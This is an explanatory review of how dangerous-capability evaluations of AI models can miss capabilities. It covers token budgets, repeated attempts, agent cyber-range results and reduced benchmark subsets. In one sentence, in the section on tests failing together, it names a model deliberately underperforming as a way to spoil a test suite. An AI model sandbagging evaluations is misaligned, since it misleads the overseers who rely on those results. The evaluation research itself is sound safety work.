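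To find the chance that this estimate is no higher than y, divide the range from y to Y into thin slices. The tests in a slice of width du detect the danger with probability r(u) du and miss it with probability 1 − r(u) du. The estimate stays at or below y only if every slice misses. Multiplying these probabilities and letting the slices become infinitely thin gives

F(y) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y to Y

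This is a continuous version of the earlier formula, because (1 − p)^n is close to exp(−np) when p is small.

Bova and colleagues use the formula to study two kinds of error. Estimator bias is the average gap between the estimate and the true level. Since their tests can miss danger but never report danger that isn't there, the estimate is too low on average. Detection lag is how far models advance past a danger threshold before a test shows that they have crossed it.

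In their main example, the threshold is at level 5 and models eventually reach level 10. With a constant sensitivity of 0.5, the integral from 5 to 10 is 0.5 × 5 = 2.5, and the chance of missing the crossing is exp(−2.5), or 8%. If evaluators lack good tests for the most dangerous models and sensitivity falls to 0.1 above level 6, the integral is 0.5 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 0.9, and the chance of a miss rises to exp(−0.9), or 41%.

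The table includes a second pair of scenarios with four times the initial sensitivity. The lags, in units of danger, come from Bova and colleagues, and the other figures follow from the formula.

| Test sensitivity | Chance of missing the crossing | Average estimate when the true level is 10 | Average lag, if detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 throughout | 8% | 8.0 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 up to level 6, then 0.1 | 41% | 5.4 | 1.27 |
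| 2 throughout | under 0.1% | 9.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 up to level 6, then 0.1 | 9% | 6.4 | just under 0.5 |

The average lag is shorter in the second row than in the first, even though the tests are worse, because it counts only the crossings that evaluators detect. When tests are weak at the higher levels, evaluators detect most crossings early or not at all. A short lag in past cases is therefore not very reassuring without an estimate of how many crossings the tests missed.

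Good early results can be similarly misleading. In one simulation, developers invest heavily in tests at first and then cut back under competitive pressure. The estimates stay close to the truth while the early tests still cover the newest models. Once models exceed the tests' range, the bias in the estimates increases sharply, just past the danger threshold.

Bova and colleagues advise evaluators to divide a fixed budget between tests near the current estimated frontier and tests for more severe dangers. If evaluators spend it all near the frontier, the bias in their estimate grows, because each new round of tests is based on an estimate that was already too low. If they spend it all on a distant threshold, they can't see how quickly models are approaching it, and may conclude from the lack of detections that there is no hurry.

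In the formula, the chance of missing a crossing depends only on the total sensitivity between the threshold and the model's true level. Suppose the threshold is level 5 and a team's tests can have a total sensitivity of 2.5. If the team spreads this evenly over levels 5 to 10, the chance of a miss is 61% when models reach level 6 and falls to 8% only at level 10. If it puts all of it between levels 5 and 6, the chance is 8% at level 6. The best tests for detecting a crossing are therefore those just above the threshold. But a team with only those tests could never report a level above 6, so it also needs harder ones to measure how far past the threshold a model has gone.

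### Which conclusions survive weaker assumptions

A single scale can't fully describe how dangerous a model is. A model may be strong at hacking and weak at biology, and it may fail an easy test but pass a harder one. Evaluators can apply the formula to each capability separately, but then they have to divide their budget. Splitting the effort in the 8% example equally between two capabilities raises the chance of a miss to 29% for each, and splitting it between five raises it to 61%. Separate scales also leave out dangers that arise only when a model combines several abilities, a problem Bova and colleagues list for further work.

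Ruling out false positives matters even more, because the estimate is the highest detected level and a single false alarm can set it. If a model is at level 4, below the threshold, and the tests produce false alarms at a rate of 0.05 per unit between levels 5 and 10, they would show a crossing 22% of the time (1 − exp(−0.25)). With false alarms, the estimate is no longer a lower bound on the danger, and adding tests can push it too high. METR faced this problem with the disputed successes of GPT-5.6 Sol.

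Tests also tend to fail together. A broken tool, a poor scaffold or a model that deliberately underperforms can spoil a whole suite. If there is a 10% chance of such a common failure, the 8% chance of a miss rises to 17%, and extra tests cannot bring it below 10%. The same problem affects (1 − p)^n. A team can reduce the risk of a common failure by using a second scaffold or another group of evaluators, which may help more than repeating the same setup.

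The sensitivities of 0.5 and 0.1 are illustrations. Bova and colleagues considered published evaluations by METR and Apollo Research and concluded that they could not easily derive real sensitivities from them. The 8% and 41% are therefore not estimates of how often evaluators miss dangerous models, and the formula doesn't determine what share of a budget should go to harder tests. Kaur's positive controls would be one way to measure sensitivity, but only up to the level of the most capable model available as a control.

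The case for testing above the threshold doesn't depend on these numbers. Removing tests can never make detection more likely if the remaining tests stay the same, whether or not the tests are independent. Good results at low levels of danger are also weak evidence of how well the tests work at higher levels. The case for also testing near the frontier is less certain because it depends on how quickly models improve and whether decision-makers would act on an early warning.

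### Deciding where the next attempt goes

A later paper, *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (Maji and Ghose Chowdhury, 2026), examines how to allocate attempts within one round of testing. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury note that ordinary agent benchmarks test a harmless lookup as often as an irreversible payment. Their method uses the results so far to choose the next scenario, giving priority to those where a failure would do the most harm. With 50 trials, it found 86% of the failures, weighted by impact, that a perfectly informed tester could have found, compared with 25% when the trials were divided equally. The advantage shrank as the number of trials approached the number of scenarios.

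Part of this gain comes from knowing in advance which failures matter most. For an unfamiliar capability, evaluators may have to guess, and a wrong guess would direct attempts toward failures that matter less. The method also selects from scenarios that someone has already written, whereas Bova and colleagues consider tests for levels of danger that no model has yet reached.

*Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) considers a team that has run every prompt a few times and can retest only some of them. It ranks the prompts that have not yet produced a failure by how likely they are to produce one later, and compares this ranking with random selection. Such a ranking could help with AISI's plan to follow quick automated tests with closer expert work, by directing some of that work to cases that passed the quick tests. The team should still retest a few prompts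 at random, because otherwise it would never learn which failures the ranking misses.

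## Experiments that give the same model a larger budget

The success rate p in the formula (1 − p)^n depends partly on how long each attempt may last. If a task takes ten million tokens and the software stops every attempt at two million, p is zero and a thousand repeats will all fail. To find out whether a cap is hiding an ability, evaluators have to raise it for the same model on the same tasks. AISI did this in several studies in 2026.

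### How AISI raised the cap

McFadyen and colleagues tested three generations of models from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three from OpenAI (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4). Their five benchmarks cover command-line work (TerminalBench 2.0), repairs to real software (SWE-Bench Pro), advanced mathematics (FrontierMath), medical conversations (HealthBench) and expert questions from many fields (Humanity's Last Exam). They added existing AISI data from ten models on 71 capture-the-flag tasks, with a cap of 50 million tokens, and from five models on a simulated corporate network, with a cap of 100 million.

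A high cap has no effect if the agent stops long before reaching it. The context window fills up after a few hundred thousand tokens, so the scaffold used context compaction, in which the model wrote a summary to replace the earlier messages once the record of the work passed 130,000 tokens. Agents also tend to stop after submitting an answer, so the scaffold accepted up to 999 answers per rollout and prompted the model after each one to refine it or try something different. The rollout ended if a second model judged the last three or more answers equivalent.

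In half of the rollouts on the five main benchmarks, the model received feedback on whether each answer was right. In the other half, it received only confirmation that its answer had been saved. The cyber tests always included feedback. A rollout counted as a success if any of its answers was right, which is reasonable for a flag that an attacker can check immediately but generous for an exam question, where someone would have to pick the right answer out of a dozen. When McFadyen and colleagues scored only the first or the last answer in the rollouts without feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks, though not on SWE-Bench Pro.

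They recorded how many tokens each rollout had used when it first reached its best score, then counted how many rollouts had succeeded by one million tokens, two million and so on. Using the same rollouts for every budget removes chance differences between runs from the comparison. But an agent told it had only a million tokens might have worked differently.

### What the extra tokens bought

In the cyber study that AISI ran with Irregular, agents solved another 8% or so of AISI's tasks (about six in a suite of 71) when the cap rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The average success rate may have risen by less, because agents may have solved some of these tasks in only one of several attempts.

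Success rates rose by roughly the same number of percentage points each time the budget doubled. AISI gives the example of a model that might score 5% at 2 million tokens and 30% at 50 million. At that rate, each doubling adds about 5.4 points, and reaching 50% would take about 650 million tokens. The study had too few rollouts to estimate the true success rates precisely, and it couldn't fully separate the effect of the models from that of the scaffold.

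AISI also reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25% on the two software benchmarks, and raising it to 5 million improved performance by about 22% on Humanity's Last Exam. It doesn't say whether these are percentage points or relative gains. The exam figure can't be an average gain in points across the six models, because McFadyen and colleagues found an average gain of 11.9 points over a much wider range, from 64,000 to 5 million tokens. Both figures are therefore probably relative. The six models averaged about 66% on the software benchmarks at the highest budgets, so a 25% relative gain would mean a rise of about 13 points, from 53%.

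McFadyen and colleagues measured a different gain, from the top of the range of budgets that other evaluators normally use:

| Benchmark | Top of the usual range (tokens) | AISI's cap (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench 2.0 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| FrontierMath (12 tasks) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
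| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| HealthBench (hard tasks) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The small software gains are consistent with the 25% improvement, because most of that improvement comes at token budgets below the top of the usual range. Published limits for TerminalBench are equivalent to between 0.9 million and 7.3 million tokens, so a team at the lower end would have missed much of the improvement that a team at the upper end would have seen. The gains on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam varied widely between models.

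Newer models generally benefited more from large budgets than older models did, gaining more points per tenfold increase in tokens on the capture-the-flag tasks, FrontierMath and TerminalBench. They solved harder tasks and succeeded more consistently on the tasks they could solve. A low token cap can therefore make a new model look closer in ability to its predecessor than it is. However, AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite.

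### How a cap removes the longest tasks

To see which tasks suffer most from a cap, AISI compared the time a skilled person would need for a task with the fewest tokens any agent had used to solve it. The data cover 78 of its own cyber tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks. The relationship is a power law:

tokens needed ≈ a × (human time)^b, with b between about 0.7 and 1.0

A task that takes a person ten times as long therefore needs 5 to 10 times as many tokens.

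Suppose a model needs one million tokens per hour of human work, and a suite has 70 tasks of up to two hours and 30 tasks of eight hours or more. With unlimited tokens, the model would solve 50 of the short tasks and 10 of the long ones, for a score of 60%. A cap of 2.5 million tokens wouldn't affect the short tasks, but the model would run out of tokens on every long one. The overall score would fall only to 50%, but the model would solve none of the long tasks, and an evaluator might conclude that it can't do a day's work on its own.

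AISI estimated models' time horizons on cyber tasks, meaning the length of task they complete 80% of the time, a stricter standard than METR's usual 50%. Raising the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the horizon at the frontier from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. One recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours.

These six- or sevenfold increases took 20 times the tokens. If tokens were the only limit, the power law would predict a 20- to roughly 70-fold increase (20^(1/b)). So the token cap accounts for some of the failures on long tasks, but models also fail for other reasons.

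The low cap also makes progress appear slower. For models released over the past year, the horizon trend is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, because the low cap reduces the newest models' measured horizons the most. AISI had earlier estimated, with the low cap, that horizons had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. A trend 60% steeper would shorten the doubling time to about 3 months, though the two estimates cover different periods. A regulator that relied on the slower trend would expect models to cross a capability threshold later than they do.

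The power law is less certain than the horizon results. AISI has tested it only on cyber and software tasks, the data are widely scattered, and human time is an imperfect measure of difficulty. Only solved tasks have a token count, so the fit leaves out long tasks that needed more tokens than the cap allowed, which probably makes the fitted exponent too low. AISI's rule of thumb is steeper: thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week-long task. That is roughly a thousandfold increase from a minute to an hour, whereas an exponent of 1 would give a 60-fold increase.

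### Results on simulated networks

Tasks with many steps give a more detailed picture, because evaluators can count the steps an agent completed. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* covers seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. The models attempted attacks on two cyber ranges, a corporate network that takes 32 steps and an industrial control system that takes 7.

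With a budget of 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed on the corporate network rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. This must be a relative gain, because 59 percentage points would mean 19 more steps, which would bring Opus 4.6's average to about 29, and the best single run reached only 22. If the 59% applies to Opus 4.6, its average rose to between 15 and 16 steps.

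Using the extra tokens required no special skill from the person running the agent. On the industrial system, the newest models averaged 1.2 to 1.4 steps, and no run completed more than three.

According to McFadyen and colleagues, a 2026 version of Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both ranges. AISI found that no model finished the corporate range with a budget below 30 million tokens, so an evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have recorded no completions. AISI's estimates of how long a human expert would take to finish the corporate range vary from 14 to 20 hours.

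### One long attempt or several short ones

An evaluator with 10 million tokens for a task can spend them on one long rollout or on ten rollouts of one million each. Short rollouts give the agent fresh starts, which help if it went wrong early. A long rollout lets it build on what it has learned. McFadyen and colleagues compared the two at the same total budget, counting a task as solved if at least one rollout solved it:

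| Benchmark | One long rollout | Ten short rollouts | Total budget at which ten become better |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | About 23,000 tokens |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | About 219,000 tokens |
| TerminalBench 2.0 | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million tokens |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million tokens |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million tokens |

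Splitting the budget into ten short attempts worked far better than one long attempt on the two question-and-answer benchmarks. On the other three, where the agent works in a computing environment and its changes carry over from step to step, splitting helped only when each attempt had at least about half a million tokens. Newer models gained less from splitting, and on FrontierMath the three newest did slightly worse with ten attempts than with one.

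The HealthBench gain is probably too high. A second model grades the answers, and its scores often differ from those of stronger judges by more than 0.2 on a scale that runs roughly from 0 to 1. Taking the best of ten attempts keeps the upward errors and discards the downward ones, which undercuts McFadyen and colleagues' argument that the errors cancel out because they go up as often as down. The gain on Humanity's Last Exam is more reliable because the grader there almost never accepted a wrong answer.

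Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Slow Down*, asked when a long session stops being worth continuing. They gave four agents up to 100 million tokens on 14 open-ended problems, such as packing shapes tightly or speeding up code, where every submission gets a score. They compared solutions using Elo ratings, which turn wins and losses into points, as in chess.

Independent restarts provide a simple baseline. If one side makes ten attempts and the other makes one, each of the eleven attempts is equally likely to be the best, so the side with more attempts wins 10 times out of 11. Those ten-to-one odds correspond to a difference of 400 Elo points. Restarts therefore gain 400 points for each tenfold increase in tokens, whatever the task.

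Early in a session, several agents gained more by continuing than they would have by restarting. All four kept improving up to 100 million tokens, but by then restarting would have gained them more. On one packing problem, Liu and colleagues split 100 million tokens into three sessions. This scored 264 points higher than one long session and 355 points higher than ten short ones, which correspond to winning about 82% and 89% of comparisons. Sessions of about 33 million tokens are consistent with AISI's hands-on tasks, where attempts had to be fairly long before restarts helped. For such tasks, a few long rollouts look like a better default than a single session or many short ones, though the best split will vary with the model.

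### What the 82% in *The Capability Frontier* measures

Combining many attempts can produce dramatic figures. Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026) had 21 models answer each question in 16 benchmarks ten times. Their paper, *The Capability Frontier*, is subtitled "Benchmarks Miss 82% of Model Performance", which could easily be read to mean that ordinary tests reveal only 18% of what a model can do.

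The 82% is the average reduction in errors across the benchmarks (82.4% before rounding). For each benchmark, Fowler and colleagues compared the error rate of the best single model with that of all 21 models together, assuming a perfect judge that picked the right answer whenever one of the 210 answers was right. Average accuracy rose from 82.4% (the same figure by coincidence) to 95.2%, so the best single model's accuracy was already about 87% of the group's.

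Averaging the cuts in errors gives a lot of weight to benchmarks that were nearly solved. On a set of Python problems, accuracy rose from 97.4% to 100%, which counts as a 100% cut. On Terminal-Bench, accuracy rose much more, from 40.8% to 74.2%, but errors fell by only 56%.

Most of the gain came from using different models. One answer from each of the 21 models gave an accuracy of 91.7%, and nine more from each added only 3.5 points. Fowler and colleagues don't report how much the best model would gain from ten tries of its own, which would show whether a capability had been missed in that model.

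The abstract describes the comparison as matched in cost, but the average cost per task rose from $0.17 to $9.34, about 55 times as much, even though the judge was free. In a separate estimate, a perfect selector that chooses one model for each question before seeing any answers cuts errors by 54%. Both figures are relevant to what a user with access to every model could do, but neither measures how much an evaluation of one model has missed.

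### Where more computing did not help

HealthBench scores hardly changed with longer rollouts. All six models levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. Nearly all of these rollouts ended because the model kept giving equivalent answers, not because it reached the cap. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its work, for example by running code, and a medical conversation offers no such check. But HealthBench scores rose when models got fresh attempts, so even here a flat curve for one long attempt doesn't show that a model has reached its limit.

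Li, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*, found that longer runs could make agents worse. They tested ten models on searching, coding, reasoning and using tools, and in some of these tests they made the agent keep working until its conversation reached a set length. Accuracy usually rose at first, then levelled off or fell, and in some cases it never rose. Agents sometimes abandoned correct answers they had reached in shorter runs. Periodic summaries and advice from GPT-5 didn't prevent this in the models and tasks where Li and colleagues tried them.

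Part of the disagreement with AISI comes from scoring. AISI's curves can't fall, because a rollout keeps credit for a right answer even if the model later changes it. Li and colleagues measured whether the agent's answer was still right at the end. Their main detailed example also stops when the conversation reaches 128,000 tokens, just before AISI's scaffold would have made its first summary, and they left out recent methods that compress the conversation. Their results are a fair guide to tasks where nobody can tell which answer is right. AISI's scoring is better suited to cyberattacks, where success is usually obvious to the attacker.

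The same issue affects repeated attempts. When Li and colleagues increased the number of attempts from one to four, the share of tasks with at least one right answer rose by about half. But the agents often failed to pick the right answer, and GPT-5 was generally no better at choosing.

In security work, the effect of a larger budget depends on the task. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) tested agents on capture-the-flag challenges and on investigations of past attacks. On the challenges, Claude Opus 4.8 cost the most, $95, and solved 76%, while GPT-5.5 solved 94% for $42. On the investigations, Opus 4.8 scored 94% for $29, and GPT-5.5, set to a high level of reasoning, scored 81% for $65. As on GAIA, the model that cost more did not reliably score higher, but these comparisons don't show how either model would have scored with a larger budget.

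When Kassianik and colleagues raised DeepSeek v4 Flash's budget from $0.80 to $2.10 per attempt, its score on the challenges increased from 76% to 86%. On the investigations, doubling the budget from $2.10 to $4.20 raised the score only from 73.0% to 73.9%. The investigations come from an old public competition, and some models could answer many of the questions without tools, so memorized answers may have affected the scores.

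### Does an expensive success matter?

One objection to very large budgets is that few malicious users would pay for them. If each doubling of the budget brings the same small gain, hiring a skilled person must eventually become cheaper. For the tasks AISI has tested, budgets still seem to be some way below that point. McFadyen and colleagues list a limit of about $80 for a rollout on the corporate network, a task that would take an expert at least 14 hours.

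The usual reply is that prices fall, so an ability that is too expensive for most people today may be cheap within a year or two. AISI argues that this is a reason to measure it now. The number of tokens needed may fall too. McFadyen and colleagues measured output tokens on six benchmarks, and on four of them newer models needed fewer for the tasks they could solve.

*The Price of Progress* (2025) seems to show the opposite. The price per token generally fell, but the cost of running the best available model on three well-known benchmarks rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year, because the top scores required more and more computing. Both trends can hold at once because a given level of performance gets cheaper over time, while the newest level is expensive when it first appears. A team that keeps its spending per task constant may therefore detect new abilities only after they have become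 affordable, when there is less time to prepare safeguards.

How much to spend on an evaluation depends on the threat. A state-backed group can afford a large budget, so a low score at a small budget is weak evidence of what such a group could do with the model. Results at small budgets are more relevant to novices with little money. McFadyen and colleagues therefore recommend reporting scores across a range of budgets. Readers often can't tell even which single budget an evaluator used. Of 61 published sources that McFadyen and colleagues examined, 42 gave no token limit.

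AISI now tests models at several budgets and is trying to define a "minimum informative budget" by checking whether the range of tasks a model can solve has stopped growing. On the capture-the-flag suite, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens, so AISI would have to use larger budgets or predict those results from runs with fewer tokens.

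## Re-analyses that ask how many test items are enough

Higher token budgets make each task more expensive, so teams that want long rollouts have a reason to run fewer tasks. To find out how few are enough, researchers have re-analysed recorded results. They take a table of which models passed which items (questions or tasks) of a benchmark, and treat some of the models as old and the rest as new. They choose a small subset of items using only the old models' results. They then predict each new model's full score or rank from its results on that subset alone, and check the prediction against the full record. Researchers can compare many ways of choosing the subset at little cost because they don't have to run any model again.

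The idea became popular in 2024, when Perlitz and colleagues studied how much computing HELM needs for a reliable ranking and produced a reduced version, Flash-HELM. The same year, Maia Polo and colleagues released tinyBenchmarks, which estimates a model's score on a whole benchmark from about 100 questions. It groups questions that had similar results across the old models and keeps the most typical question from each group, as Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta explain in *How Reliable Is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (2025). *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) distinguishes this kind of estimation from predicting a model's scores on benchmarks it was never run on, the subject of *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026).

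### What one item tells about a model

To decide which questions behave alike, tinyBenchmarks uses item response theory, a statistical model that estimates the difficulty of test items and the ability of test takers together. In its two-parameter version, the chance that a model with ability θ passes an item is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

The difficulty, b, is the ability at which the chance of passing is 50%. The discrimination, a, sets how steeply the chance rises around that point. Researchers fit θ, a and b to the recorded passes and failures. If they fix a at 1 for every item, they get the simpler Rasch model. They can also give each model several abilities, so that a model can be strong in mathematics and weak in law.

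Suppose a weaker model has ability 0, a stronger one has ability 1, and every item has a discrimination of 1:

| Item | Difficulty | Weaker model passes | Stronger model passes | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | −4 | 98.2% | 99.3% | 1.1 |
| Middling | 0.5 | 38% | 62% | 24 |
| Hard | 5 | 0.7% | 1.8% | 1.1 |

Both models nearly always pass the easy item and nearly always fail the hard one, so those results rarely help to tell them apart. The middling item does much better. Statisticians measure this with item information:

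I(θ) = a² × p × (1 − p)

With a = 1, an item that the model passes half the time has an information of 0.25. At a pass rate of 90% this falls to 0.09, and at 99% to about 0.01. Information adds up across items, and the standard error of the ability estimate is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total information. A standard error of 0.3 requires a total of about 11.1, which is 45 items at a 50% pass rate, 124 at 90%, or more than 1,100 at 99%.

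Item information is an average over passing and failing, and the hard item scores low because passes are so rare. But a pass on the hard item is stronger evidence of ability than a pass on the middling one, which matters to anyone looking for new capabilities. The stronger model is 2.7 times as likely as the weaker one to pass the hard item, but only 1.6 times as likely to pass the middling one. The formula also assumes that the hard item measures the same ability as the others, which may be wrong if it needs a skill that no earlier model had.

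### Adaptive testing

The most informative items for a model are those it passes about half the time, but evaluators don't know in advance which those are. An adaptive test finds them along the way. Before it starts, the team estimates the difficulty of every item from old results. Suppose it uses the Rasch model and assumes that abilities follow a bell curve around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The test then runs as follows:

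1. The new model starts with an estimated ability of 0, so the software picks an item of difficulty 0.
2. The model passes, and the estimate rises to about 0.4.
3. The software picks an item of difficulty 0.4. The model fails, and the estimate, recalculated from both results, drops to about 0.07.
4. The software continues in this way until the standard error is small enough or the budget runs out.

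To calculate the score, the software uses the final ability estimate to predict the model's chance of passing each item that wasn't run. It adds these chances to the number of actual passes and divides by the number of items in the benchmark. The share of items passed can't serve as the score because the software chose items that the model passes about half the time.

*Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) evaluates adaptive testing on records from a data-analysis agent with tens of thousands of monthly users. Each time the developers changed the agent, they retested it on 519 questions, which took about three hours. The paper covers 574 of these runs over 52 days, using the first 287 to estimate question difficulties and the other 287 to test its methods. An adaptive test that allowed for several abilities needed 200 questions, 39% of the benchmark, to get within 1.03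 percentage points of the full score on average. With 200 random questions, the average error was 1.79 points, and random sampling needed more than 300 questions to reduce it to 1.03.

Adaptive testing that modeled only one ability did worse than random sampling at every budget up to 75 questions. With 50 questions, its average error was 6.5 points, compared with 4.4 for random sampling. She and Lin suggest that modeling several abilities helps because the software can pick questions about abilities it hasn't yet covered. A team with a small budget and a poor statistical model may therefore do better drawing questions at random.

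Although adaptive testing was more accurate, She and Lin adopted a fixed subset. They sorted the questions by difficulty, divided the list into equal groups and kept the middle question of each. With 200 questions, the average error was 1.40 points. A fixed subset lets developers compare results on the same questions across runs and run all the questions at once. Adaptive testing needs each result before choosing the next question. If each rollout takes two hours, 50 tasks take 100 hours in sequence but only two in parallel. For long agent tasks, that delay could use up much of a pre-release testing window. Choosing tasks in batches would shorten the delay but lose some precision.

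The fixed subset also worked for five other families of agents without adjustment. With 200 questions, the average error was 1.47 points over 299 runs, compared with 1.86 for random sampling. She and Lin didn't measure how often a partial test would have missed a drop in performance or changed a decision to release. Either could happen even when the error in the total score is small, because one point is about five of the 519 questions, and an agent that gains five abilities and loses five others keeps the same score.

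### How small a subset can be

Yauney and colleagues asked whether a subset of a benchmark ranks two models correctly. For each subset, they found the smallest difference in full-benchmark accuracy at which the subset ranks the better model first at least 80% of the time. They used recorded results for 366 models on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and for 470 models on MMLU-Pro (a harder version) and two other benchmarks.

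With 10 questions, no method could consistently rank models less than 3.5 points apart on MMLU-Pro. The best method at that size, Anchor Points, groups similar questions and picks one from each group. Other methods needed much larger gaps between models. On MMLU, tinyBenchmarks needed at least 12.5 points and random sampling at least 20. The advantage of careful selection disappeared as the subsets grew. With about 250 questions, random sampling was competitive on the three larger benchmarks, and the methods could distinguish models about 2 points apart.

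Whether a 2-point limit is good enough depends on which models a team compares. Yauney and colleagues looked at 32 models of the same size, most of which scored between 27% and 40% on MMLU-Pro. With 25 questions, no method could consistently rank pairs that differed by less than 5 points, and about half of the pairs were that close. Even with 1,000 questions, about a fifth of the pairs were too close to rank. Small subsets usually identify the top models, because those models score far above most of the others. But an evaluator usually wants to compare a new frontier model with its predecessor or closest rival, and that difference may be small.

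Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, make a stronger case for careful selection. Their method picks questions that each predict the full score well but overlap little with one another. It then uses regression to predict the full score from results on single questions and pairs of questions. They tested it on seven benchmarks from a public leaderboard, using results from 30 old models and 10% of the questions. The root-mean-square error, which gives extra weight to large misses, was 1.93 points, compared with 3.54 for random sampling. Random sampling would need roughly 27% of the questions to match the method's accuracy. For routine checks on models that resemble earlier ones, careful selection can therefore save more than half of the questions that random sampling would need.

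### Agent benchmarks and the middle-difficulty filter

Many agent benchmarks have fewer than 250 tasks, and even the full set often can't separate two agents. In *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks*, Srinivasan and Menzies (2026) examined seven benchmarks from the HAL leaderboard, including a small version of SWE-bench with 48 usable tasks. To compare two agents, they counted only the tasks that one passed and the other failed. If the agents were equally good, each would have a 50% chance of winning any of these tasks. One or the other would win all of five such tasks 6.25% of the time, and all of six 3.1% of the time. The smallest lead that can meet the usual 5% standard is therefore six tasks, or 12.5 percentage points on a 48-task benchmark. If each agent wins some of the disputed tasks, the lead has to be larger.

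They then took the agents that no cheaper agent matched or beat and ordered them by cost. In 27 of the 35 steps from one agent to the next, the gain in accuracy was too small to rule out chance. A subset of test items that reproduces a leaderboard's order may therefore be reproducing differences that are partly random.

Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, proposes shortening agent benchmarks by running new agents only on tasks that 30% to 70% of past attempts solved. The filter is based on item information, which is highest at a pass rate of 50%. Ndzomga tested it on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and seven HAL benchmarks. SciCode didn't qualify because it had only four tasks of medium difficulty, too few for the filter. On the other seven, the filter cut each benchmark's tasks by 44% to 70%, and the total from 1,006 to 373.

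Ndzomga predicted agents' rankings more reliably than their scores. The measure of agreement between rankings was Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two lists have the same order and 0 when they are unrelated. For the best selection method on each benchmark, the correlation averaged at least 0.90 in every type of test, including tests on agents with unfamiliar scaffolds. The predicted scores explained 90% of the variation in actual scores when the test agent was similar to those used for selection, but only 65% when its scaffold was unfamiliar. A plausible reason is that a scaffold that adds about ten points to every agent's score would change the scores but not their order.

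These rank correlations are probably inflated. An agent's result on the chosen tasks is also part of its full score, so a lucky pass raises both. If all agents were equally good and their scores differed only by luck, scores on a random half of the tasks would still correlate at about 0.7 with the full scores. Yauney and colleagues avoided this problem by also checking their subsets against questions they had held back. When they chose questions from a benchmark as a whole, the results hardly changed, but those benchmarks had thousands of questions. Most of the HAL data come from a single attempt per task, so luck matters more.

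The filter's advantage over random sampling also varied by benchmark. Its average rank correlation on Terminal-Bench was 0.98, the same as for random subsets of equal size. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research, it was 0.90, compared with 0.78 for random subsets. Random subsets varied more from one draw to the next, and the worst had a correlation of 0.54 on a benchmark where the filter averaged 0.92.

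Keeping only the hardest tasks gave the worst rankings, because agents that all fail the same tasks can't be told apart. Ndzomga concludes that the hardest tasks add noise and that dropping them accounts for most of the filter's success. By contrast, She and Lin kept questions from the whole range of difficulty, and their subset was the best of the fixed ones at most budgets. But they wanted to recover an agent's full score with 519 questions, and that score depends on the hard questions too. Ndzomga also tried selecting tasks from all levels of difficulty, but this ranked agents less well than the filter, with an average correlation of 0.875 compared with 0.91.

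Srinivasan and Menzies found that a team that ran mostly middling tasks would also underestimate the cost of the full SWE-bench set by 20.4%. If the team estimated $1,000 for a full run, the bill would be about $1,256.

The share of tasks that can be cut depends on the benchmark. In *CUA-Speedrun*, Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest subsets that kept the rank correlation at 0.95 or higher for agents that operate a desktop computer. They left out one agent at a time, chose tasks using the others' results, and predicted the missing agent's score. OSWorld needed 50 of its 295 tasks, but the harder OSWorld 2.0 needed 52 of 63. Two other benchmarks needed 26 of 143 and 38 of 184. A few dozen tasks were enough each time, so the larger benchmarks had the largest reductions. Difficult agent benchmarks are often small because their tasks are expensive to build, so they may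 have few tasks to cut.

### Models stronger than the old ones

In most of these tests, the old and new models covered a similar range of ability. An evaluator of frontier models often faces a model that is stronger than any in the records. To imitate this, Bowyer and colleagues chose questions using 30 models from the weaker half of the leaderboard and then predicted the scores of the strongest 30%. The subsets again had 10% of the questions:

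| Method | Typical error, similar models (points) | Typical error, stronger models (points) | Pairs in the right order, similar models | Pairs in the right order, stronger models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowyer and colleagues' selection and regression | 1.93 | 11.36 | 92% | 76% |
| tinyBenchmarks | 2.35 | 4.28 | 90% | 87% |
| Random sampling | 3.54 | 3.82 | 88% | 88% |
| Random sampling with a correction | 3.02 | 3.57 | 88% | 88% |

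The method that did best on similar models had the largest error on stronger ones, while random sampling was almost unaffected. Most of the strong models were probably off by a fairly similar amount, because the average miss of 10.5 points was close to the typical error of 11.36. The estimates were probably too low, since Bowyer and colleagues found that their method tends to underestimate models at the top of the range. They warn against using such subsets for models much stronger or weaker than the old ones.

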